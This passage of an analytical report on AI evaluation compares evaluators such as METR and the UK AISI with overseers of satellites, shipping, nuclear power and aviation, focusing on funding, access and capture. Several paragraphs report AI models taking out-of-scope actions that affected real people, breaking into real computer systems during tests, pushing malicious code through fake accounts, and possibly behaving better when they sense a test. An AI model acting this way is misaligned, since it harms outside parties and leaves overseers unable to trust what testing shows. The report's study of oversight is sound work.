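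The British institute, AISI, also relies on companies' consent, but its recent work shows that tests run with consent can produce uncomfortable results. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, which a tester with only the public product could hardly have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. AISI published an account on 4 August.

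AISI and Anthropic later disagreed publicly about why newer models behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. An institute could therefore get everything it asked for from a company and still not know how the model behaves when it believes it is not being tested.

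The two countries differ more in what they publish than in the access they have, since the American centre stopped publishing its safety results in 2026. The public benefits little from a company's agreement to testing if the government withholds the findings.

### FrontierMath and the money

The clearest known problem with company funding involves Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

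Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch's contract prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. In January 2025, after critics raised the matter online, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu described a verbal agreement that the company would not train on them. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke it, but outsiders couldn't check. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. That does not show cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power.

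Epoch then explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them, and withheld the solutions to about fifty from OpenAI to get a cleaner test. These changes addressed the right faults. A company can reasonably pay for a hard test of its products, but OpenAI could also see most of the answers, and its contract kept readers from learning of the arrangement when they most needed to know.

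Donations mostly fund the main outside evaluators. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including over $34 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. One of the smaller grants was for FrontierMath. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is roughly seven times the American centre's yearly budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

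Donations remove the simplest kind of pressure, because the company being tested pays no fee that it could cancel, but an indirect connection remains. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan estimates the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year and links it to two stock market listings. If donors' wealth comes from AI shares, an evaluator's future income depends partly on the success of the industry it examines.

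This dependence is much weaker than dependence on a direct fee. A single critical review is unlikely to affect a donor's wealth much, and people who fund AI safety presumably want strict evaluators. The dependence could matter more if many evaluators relied on the same few donors and those donors disliked a particular line of criticism. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which drew partly on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring.

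### Staff who know each other

There seems to be no public count of how many people move between institutes, evaluators and companies, but people have moved in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR later separated, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves show that the two sides recruit from the same small group of people, but not that anyone softened a finding.

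Higher pay draws people to the companies. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 (around $190,000), while Anthropic advertised some research jobs in the United States at about $315,000 to $560,000. The comparison is rough because the jobs were in different countries, and salaries at the companies have probably changed since.

METR openly acknowledges that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some company employees. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

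Shared friends and a shared office could produce the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators, even if everyone is honest. But a tester who has never worked near a frontier model may not understand its faults. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. This is useful for readers but does not change whom METR's staff trust.

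### Cooperation or capture?

Gyges answers the question in that title with a flat no. METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and it has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor after a bad report.

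The earlier calculation of what it costs to buy a supervisor's silence assumed that a company had to spend four dollars to give the supervisor one dollar's worth of benefit. The threat of losing access also changes that calculation, because access can cost the company little and still be very valuable to an evaluator that cannot work without it. If each dollar's worth of access cost the company only 50 cents, a company with $200 million at stake could offer access worth $400 million to the evaluator, compared with $50 million in ordinary favours. No evaluator is likely to value access that highly, so the company's budget would hardly limit its offer, and much would depend on whether the evaluator was willing to walk away.

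Outside review can still lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might have missed it for longer if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outside reader.

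METR has also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, spending three weeks on each, and found new weaknesses in both. Bollinger and colleagues describe ways to look for problems without a company's help, such as studying conversations that users have posted online, but they accept that much of the most revealing evidence is in records only companies hold. An evaluator that refused all cooperation to protect its independence would therefore lose most of its evidence.

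METR can be honest and still have little power, so Gyges's objection alone is not a charge of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that METR's judgements had shifted towards Anthropic's interests and that the company helped cause the shift. So far the record points the other way. METR criticised Anthropic in May, received much deeper access in August and criticised it again in October and November. A company trying to make its evaluator less critical would more likely have narrowed the access after May. But none of these reviews is known to have delayed a release, so Anthropic has not yet had to accept a large loss to keep giving METR access.

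A review that threatened a major release would better show whether an evaluator was cooperating with a company or had been captured by it. If they were cooperating, the evaluator would keep its access and publish on terms both sides had agreed beforehand. Signs of capture would include the company renegotiating those terms once it knew the result, offering the next contract to a gentler evaluator, or receiving steadily milder reviews while testers without such ties kept finding the same faults.

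The redactions need a different check because the public version doesn't show what was removed. A second evaluator, or a government institute with no stake in METR's conclusions, could read the full text and report whether the removed passages were trade secrets or unfavorable findings. METR has done part of this for Anthropic's own risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) records that Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without the redactions. Nobody is publicly known to have done the same for the cuts Anthropic made to METR's assessment in November.

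## What became of earlier international bodies in which companies had a stake?

METR has had close access to Anthropic for only a few months, which is too short to learn how an overseer fares when a company changes its owners or plans. Some older international bodies have been through several such changes. Governments turned two satellite organisations, Intelsat and Inmarsat, into private companies and kept small treaty bodies to supervise them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, stayed public, but its member states may bring company employees into its meetings.

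### A company with most of the votes

Governments founded Intelsat on 20 August 1964 to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) allowed each state to invest directly or name a "communications entity, public or private" to do so. Most members chose a ministry, a post office or a national telephone operator. The United States chose the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a company that Congress had authorised in 1962 and that sold shares to telephone companies and the public.

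Members paid for the satellites, owned them and voted in proportion to fixed quotas. Comsat held 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could make them alone as long as enough other members were present.

Decisions on budgets, satellite designs, large contracts and some other matters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, Comsat, held, so Comsat needed support from other members. Britain and France together had enough votes, but France and West Germany together fell just short. If the committee still could not agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches after sixty days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 extra votes, slightly more than Britain's 8.4.

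The other members could block a proposal Comsat supported on these major questions only if members holding more than 26.5 of their 39 votes opposed it. They could never pass anything against Comsat's wishes. Everyone's quota would shrink as new members joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so Comsat would keep at least 83% of its 61%, or about 50.6%.

Comsat also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended satellite designs, selected most contractors and operated the satellites. The members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000 and Comsat's own fee, which was one of the matters that required other members' votes. But Comsat held most of the votes on the committee that judged its work, and supplied most of the committee's information.

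There were good reasons to accept this arrangement. The United States had the rockets and much of the technology, and Intelsat put its first satellite into orbit within a year. A body whose members had equal power might well have taken longer.

The founders had agreed from the start to replace these arrangements, ideally by 1970. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* records that Intelsat had by then grown from 11 countries to more than 80. The new agreement limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board and moved management from Comsat to the organisation's own staff over several years. The change needed the support of members holding two-thirds of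 the quotas, so the United States could have blocked it.

Intelsat therefore shows that a dominant company can lose control of a joint body without a crisis, if the founders set a date for renegotiation and the leading state cooperates. Forethought borrows this idea for its Intelsat-style AI project. Its draft is an interim treaty that members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The comparison is weakest here because the United States gave up a majority in a telephone and television network in 1973, while a government that controlled the world's most capable AI would have much more to lose by sharing power.

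### Competitors and the ORBIT Act

Intelsat had little competition for its first twenty years. Its treaty required members to consult it before using another international satellite system, so that they would not cause it significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international systems were in the American national interest. One of the new companies, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year the first transatlantic fibre-optic telephone cable opened.

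The private operators reasonably complained that Intelsat, as a treaty organisation, had legal immunities and tax exemptions. They also objected that many of its owners were national telephone monopolies that decided which satellite companies could do business in their countries, so competitors had to ask part-owners of Intelsat for permission to compete with it.

Intelsat's members agreed in principle in 1999 to turn it into a company. In March 2000 the US Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act, which required the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to restrict Intelsat's services in the American market unless it privatised in a way that promoted competition. The threat was serious because the United States was Intelsat's largest user and owner. Intelsat transferred its satellites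 to a new private company on 18 July 2001. The remaining treaty body attributes the decision to privatise to "regulatory and competitive pressures" in a brochure (ITSO, 2025).

This was absorption, but governments chose it. Supporters can argue that privatisation ended unfair privileges, let the company raise its own capital, and allowed quicker decisions than more than 140 states could make together. Treaty organisations were also no longer the only bodies that could provide satellite service. The gain in competition was less lasting, because Intelsat bought its competitor PanAmSat in 2006.

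An alignment consortium that only tests models would be harder to privatise than Intelsat was, since it would have little to sell. Intelsat's history is more relevant to proposals for a joint laboratory, such as MAGIC or Forethought's project, which would own valuable models and data centres. It also suggests that governments lose interest in joint ownership once private companies can provide the same service, as they already do in AI.

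### What ITSO could do when Intelsat stopped cooperating

The governments kept a small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to make sure the new company, Intelsat, honoured three "core principles". These required Intelsat to maintain global coverage and connections, serve countries that depended on it, and give customers access without discrimination. A Public Services Agreement between ITSO and the company made these duties binding.

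Conny Kullman signed that agreement for both sides, as head of the old organisation and chief executive of the new company, and his public post ended moments later. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) cites this to argue that the agreement was never an ordinary commercial contract. Governments had settled its contents beforehand, so the double signature may have changed nothing, but it meant that nobody signed for the overseer who would later have to enforce the agreement.

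The agreement required the company to fund ITSO after negotiating "in good faith". ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), its director general's report on funding, describes what followed.

| Period | Source of ITSO's money | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | A fund set up at privatisation | $1.3 million at first |
| 2013–2019 | Three-year agreements with Intelsat | About $1.8 million by 2019 |
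| July 2019–2025 | Sums that Intelsat largely set | Lower; $999,000 in the last agreement |
| Financial years 2026–2028 | Three-year agreement with SES, Intelsat's new owner | $1.2 million |

In July 2019 Intelsat cut ITSO's funding sharply and without its consent. ITSO began arbitration, using a reserve of about $620,000 for such disputes. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, before the arbitrator gave a final ruling. ITSO had used up the reserve, and several member states donated about $111,000 to keep the overseer running.

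Intelsat also argued in the bankruptcy that it could reject the whole agreement, which would have ended its public duties as well as its payments. It did not succeed, but the court never settled whether a bankrupt company could do this. Years earlier, ITSO had asked the FCC to guard against this risk by making Intelsat pledge satellites or provide a financial guarantee.

This account is ITSO's, and Intelsat might give a different one. Intelsat had enormous debts and so had obvious reasons to question every expense. Few of ITSO's complaints are about countries losing satellite service; most are about money and information. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can deprive its overseer of both than that the public suffered as a result.

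After the bankruptcy, Intelsat's former creditors owned it. Intelsat told its customers that these owners planned to cash in their investment within five years. The owners therefore had little reason to pay ITSO, the company's supervisor, more than the contract required. In July 2025 Intelsat agreed to pay $999,000 for a year in which ITSO's members had approved a budget of $1.355 million. It insisted on monthly instalments and then missed the first one.

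SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completed its $3.1 billion purchase of Intelsat that month. In December it replaced the agreement with one that was better for ITSO, though the new sum is still below the approved budget and does not refill the arbitration reserve. ITSO's finances improved because Intelsat's new owner was more willing to fund it. ITSO gained no new power, and another owner could reverse the change when the agreement expires.

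ITSO cannot fine Intelsat, and it cannot amend the Public Services Agreement without the company's consent. The agreement is vague about what information Intelsat must provide. According to ITSO, Intelsat once accepted a clearer list but later stopped following it.

The more effective powers belong to the United States and Britain, which control the licences for the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat inherited. In 2008 the FCC made the company's licences depend on the Public Services Agreement. If the company gives up the frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, an amendment to ITSO's treaty now requires both governments to give them only to operators that have signed such an agreement. ITSO's members approved the amendment in 2007, and it took effect ten years later.

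ITSO's working group wrote in 2025 that its greatest opportunity was to move from a relationship that was mainly "supervisory" to one that was more "cooperative and collaborative". That is understandable, since the company it supervises also funds it, and it could not supervise anyone without money. But an overseer captured by the company would want the same change, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was financial need or capture. Member states may not be watching closely either. ITSO has 149 members, and representatives of 85 countries attended its assembly in autumn 2026, according to its *News and Events* (2026).

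Suppose governments had built the hypothetical Kestrel in a joint laboratory, sold the laboratory, and left a small inspectorate with a right to "sufficient information". The new owner might send a monthly summary that omits the logging fault. The inspectors could call this insufficient and start arbitration, but the company would probably have replaced Kestrel with a newer model before a tribunal ruled. A government licence that lapses when the company withholds records would work faster, if the government was willing to enforce it.

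### Inmarsat and the distress calls

Inmarsat began in 1979 as an intergovernmental organisation that connected ships by satellite. Its members privatised it in April 1999, two years before Intelsat was privatised. They left the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) in place, mainly to oversee Inmarsat's part in the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which carries calls for help from ships and sends them safety warnings.

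IMSO's duty is much narrower than ITSO's and easier to measure. The IMO's criteria for a distress network include availability of at least 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year, and an inspector can add up those hours. By contrast, honest people could disagree about whether a satellite company has treated every customer in 149 countries without discrimination.

Inmarsat also had a commercial reason to cooperate. International rules require most large ships to carry distress equipment, and the IMO decides which satellite networks they may use for it. Inmarsat would therefore lose customers and revenue if the IMO withdrew its recognition. The overseer also no longer depends on one operator, because the IMO has since recognised the American company Iridium and, recently, China's BeiDou system. If one operator refused to cooperate, ships could eventually move to another.

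IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2026) with Inmarsat has clauses on information, compliance, disputes and the organisation's costs, and ITSO's agreement covers similar subjects. But IMSO's funding has arrived more reliably. According to ITSO, IMSO receives its full yearly funding at the start of the year.

ITSO's broad duty probably contributed to its trouble, but the comparison with Inmarsat is imperfect because only Intelsat went bankrupt. A third privatised operator, Eutelsat, also left behind a treaty body with fairly broad duties. ITSO describes the relationship between Eutelsat and that body as collaborative and notes that they have amended their agreement seven times since 2001. A broad duty can therefore survive if the company cooperates, but with a narrow one the overseer can more easily prove a breach when cooperation ends.

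An AI body could adopt a similar rule, such as requiring a model's logging to work in at least 99.9% of test runs. Kestrel's logging failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, so its 99.7% success rate would fall short, and the developer would have little room to dispute how the rule should be interpreted.

However, a model might keep its logs running only when it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise with a distress network. A narrow rule also omits anything nobody thought to measure, as Anthropic's instructions omitted forms in the Philadelphia case. Measurable duties would protect an AI overseer from some disputes with companies, but the overseer would therefore still need a broader power to investigate faults that no rule describes.

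### Company seats at the International Maritime Organization

States still hold all the votes at the IMO, which has not been privatised. As Prehn (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis, a majority can adopt rules that member states then enforce against the ships of countries that voted no, and even of countries outside the treaty. Shipping companies therefore have good reason to want influence over the delegates.

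In October 2017 the British research group InfluenceMap published *Corporate Capture of the IMO*, which examined who attended the International Maritime Organization's latest environmental committee meeting. Of 100 member states, 31 had brought business representatives, according to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017). The Chinese shipping group Cosco regularly advised China's delegation, and the mining company Vale advised Brazil's. InfluenceMap compared the IMO with other UN agencies and found no others where companies formally represented states in committees.

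The count is easy to exaggerate, because a country can bring one adviser from a shipowner without handing over its seat. gCaptain, a shipping news site, wrote that business figures "rather than government officials" represented 31% of nations, which suggests that companies had replaced the officials. Delegations also need people who know how ships work, and small governments may not employ any.

InfluenceMap also accused three trade associations of lobbying to delay emissions cuts until 2023 and of rejecting binding targets. The associations denied obstructing climate action (The Maritime Executive, *Corporate Capture of the IMO?*, 2017), and the IMO's secretary-general, Kitack Lim, publicly disputed the report (MarineLink, 2017). By Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the evidence shows that the industry had a motive and an opportunity, but not which decisions would have been different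 without company delegates. Six months after the report, the IMO adopted its first climate strategy, with a goal of at least halving shipping's emissions by 2050. This suggests that the industry did not have complete control, although the bad publicity may have helped get the strategy adopted.

Companies can also gain influence through ship registries. Every ship has to register in some country, and owners often choose one they have no other connection to. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have two of the largest registries, pay private firms based in Virginia to run them. The firms earn their income from shipowners, so they have reason to resist rules that might drive owners to another registry. Their staff have served on these countries' IMO delegations.

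But a state can take its seat back from a contractor, which seems to have most influence when the government is not paying attention. In 2015 the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, went to London to ask the IMO for an emissions target. His country, threatened by rising seas, later became a persistent advocate of charging ships for their emissions.

An AI consortium would probably be more exposed to this than the IMO. Only a handful of companies have built frontier models, whereas thousands own ships and many countries have maritime experts, so more states would have to borrow experts from the industry. Transparency International has proposed rules for appointing IMO delegations in *UN shipping agency climate goals at risk*, and an AI body would need such rules from the start.

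### How states blocked the net-zero framework

The IMO's recent climate negotiations do not fit InfluenceMap's explanation very well. In 2023 its members set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In April 2025, 63 states voted for a detailed plan to reach it, the Net-Zero Framework. The plan would have set increasingly strict limits on the emissions from ships' fuel, and ships that missed them would have paid into a fund intended partly to help developing countries.

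The plan still had to pass one more vote, at a meeting in October 2025. Before the meeting, the United States threatened to impose trade and port restrictions on countries that supported the plan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (CIMAC, *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*).

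The delay grew longer on 4 December 2026, when members ended another week of talks without voting on the framework, although most countries supported its core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). They will negotiate a new text in April 2027. The IMO's current secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on implementation harder (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

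The new outline is weaker. It replaces two levels of emissions targets with a single one that would split at an unspecified date. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that such investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option.

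Meanwhile the main shipping associations had begun to support a deal, at least in public. In April 2026 they urged governments to agree on a way forward. The International Chamber of Shipping, one of the three groups that InfluenceMap had accused of obstruction, said in December that it was disappointed by the lack of a deal. Its members want to know which fuels and ships to invest in. They also want a global rule to replace regional carbon charges, so their support does not necessarily mean they want a strict one.

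Companies still have influence. Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* describes delegations full of industry representatives at an earlier round, while some vulnerable countries could not afford to attend. The United States and Saudi Arabia are also among the world's largest oil producers, and their national interests are hard to separate from those of their oil companies. But powerful governments, not the companies that the IMO regulates, openly stopped the framework.

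The most useful warning for an AI consortium may be that a strong state can punish other countries outside the meeting for how they vote. Because of this, majority voting did not save the framework, and keeping company employees out of delegations would not have saved it either. The US government has already instructed its AI testing centre to resist foreign regulation of American technology, so it could plausibly threaten similar punishment to protect an American developer, even one that had asked for common rules.

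The timetable is also discouraging. If the April talks succeed, ships will have to comply from 2030, seven years after the IMO set its net-zero goal. Seven years before these talks ended, OpenAI's most advanced public language model was GPT-2, whose text often drifted off its subject within a page.

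## When has an industry improved safety by policing itself?

The main shipping associations asked for a common climate rule, but governments could not agree on one. In a few other industries, companies have set up their own bodies to make one another safer. Such a body can easily help its members look responsible while they change little, as the American chemical industry's programme may have done in its first years. But American nuclear plants and airlines became much safer while companies took a large part in their own oversight. In both industries, a public regulator that could shut a company down stayed closely involved.

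### An institute run by the utilities

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission thought plants had to do more than obey the regulations, and it urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. It now has 22 members.

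INPO is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. It is also a corporate oversight body, because its members' chief executives hold almost all of its board seats and members' dues provide most of its roughly $110 million budget. INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

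INPO inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews by about 18 to 25 people with smaller visits. Many inspectors work at other plants, which lend them to INPO for 18 to 24 months or for a single visit. They watch operators respond to simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond legal requirements. They give the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting.

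Members must keep the reports confidential because INPO believes staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. However, INPO gives copies to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, considers it nearly impossible to insure an American plant that does not belong to INPO.

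INPO has no legal authority over its members. But if it learns that a company has broken federal rules and failed to report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

### Why utilities inspect each other

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island, another accident anywhere could have turned the public against nuclear power and brought stricter rules for every plant. A well-run utility therefore had good reason to care how a badly run one trained its operators.

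The Price-Anderson Act also gave reactor owners a direct financial reason to police each other. It created what Devanney calls a "suicide pact", in which the owners of other reactors must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers.

When companies share the cost of accidents, each has a financial reason to make the others safer. As a simplified example, suppose 20 companies split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident would cost $10 billion, or $500 million each. If inspections lower the chance of an accident at the worst plant from 2% to 1% a year, each of the other 19 companies saves an expected $5 million a year, or $95 million in total. If the company at fault paid for everything itself, the others would not get these savings, and in a competitive market they might even gain its customers.

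When INPO began, utilities competed little because governments regulated their markets. A company therefore lost little by teaching another how to avoid a fault. Safety was also often profitable, since a plant that avoids unplanned shutdowns sells more electricity. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO's Jeff Place argued that costs fall when plants help each other improve.

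### How much credit does INPO deserve?

In 1980 American reactors produced well under two-thirds of the electricity they could have generated at full power. By the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. But emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO and its members want to halve the number of serious events caused by equipment and operating problems from its 2021 level, which INPO admits is proving difficult.

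INPO compiles most of these figures itself. A bigger problem is that every plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Over the same decades, the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, some poorly performing plants closed, and electricity markets began to reward reliability. Rees considered INPO highly successful. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, since its inspectors look at management and training more broadly than the regulator does, but no one can say how much.

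An industry body that works well may also tempt the regulator to do less. In *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

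GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One concerned faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. This was absorption on a very small scale, and it resulted from sensible efforts to avoid duplication. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

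Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the regulator. In 1993 a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader obtained what it described as confidential INPO findings and compared them with the NRC's milder ones. The group accused the NRC of abandoning tough regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC replied that INPO lists more problems because it examines more than public safety. That is a reasonable answer, but outsiders could not check it without the reports.

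INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, but during the 1990s it accused staff at the regulator, the NRC, of interfering in the management of plants. The NRC's chairman asked the agency's inspector general to investigate (Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*). The complaint may have been fair, but a body that inspects companies well can also become an effective advocate for them.

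### The world association before and after Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 showed that an accident in one country could threaten the industry in others. In 1989 operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also arranges for staff from one plant to review another. INPO runs one of its four regional centres, in Atlanta. Of the bodies described here, WANO is the most like a multinational consortium, but no single regulator backs it.

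In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, belonged to WANO. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, but acknowledged gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, plant design. WANO's assessment of itself was rather generous, because those subjects cover much of what went wrong at Fukushima.

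WANO reviewed each plant about once every six years. After the accident, its managing director, George Felgate, said that this was not enough and that members should be more accountable, as World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation* reports. Japan's regulator was also weak because it belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it was poorly placed to make demands that WANO had not made.

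The association then drew up 12 projects. It moved towards reviewing plants every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. It added emergency preparedness to its reviews, began reviewing companies' head offices, and introduced an assessment of each plant. Dalrymple, a trade journalist, reported that WANO planned to expand its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400.

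WANO later announced that it had completed all 12 projects, but it still did not evaluate plant designs or recommend changes to them, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Its reviewers check whether the operator properly manages the design features that safety depends on. A similar AI body might confirm that the developer of a hypothetical model, Kestrel, reviews the model's logs every week, without testing whether Kestrel can turn off the logging.

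### Airlines and the regulator at one table

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission responded by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that goal. CAST has one chair from industry and one from government. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a member, and each organisation sends senior officials who can commit it to action.

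CAST began with the types of accident that killed the most people: crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and losses of control in flight. For crashes into the ground, a team reconstructed the chain of events in ten well-documented accidents and suggested something that could have broken the chain at each point. This produced 106 possible measures. Another team then assessed whether each measure would work, who could pay for it, and how long it would take.

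To choose between projects, analysts gave every past accident a severity score and estimated how likely each project would have been to prevent it. Suppose three accidents scored 100, 60 and 40. A cockpit alarm with an 80% chance of preventing the first accident, but no effect on the others, would remove 80 of the 200 points, or 40% of the risk. A training course with a 30% chance of preventing each accident would remove 60 points, or 30%. If the course cost a tenth as much as the alarm, it would be the better project to do first.

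Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described the results in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST itself estimated that its projects had reduced the risk by 73%, slightly short of the goal. They would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million every year.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reported that fatality risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credited CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities so, as with INPO, the total does not show how much CAST contributed. The fatality rate stayed very low for years afterwards, but in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

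Individual projects are better evidence that CAST's method works. Airlines share safety data through a joint system that covers 99% of American carriers' flights. The data showed that an alarm meant to stop pilots flying into the ground often went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to discount it. A single airline might have dismissed reports of these false alarms as a local nuisance. CAST developed two remedies, and the number of reports fell.

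Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks CAST identified and may watch it more closely if it has not. The FAA can also take away an airline's right to operate. A regulator that works this closely with companies may come to trust them too much, as the FAA did when it let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Such trust was less dangerous in CAST's case because CAST looked for ways to prevent accidents and did not decide whether particular companies met safety requirements.

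### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

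Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members described the approach as persuasion without the threat of punishment.

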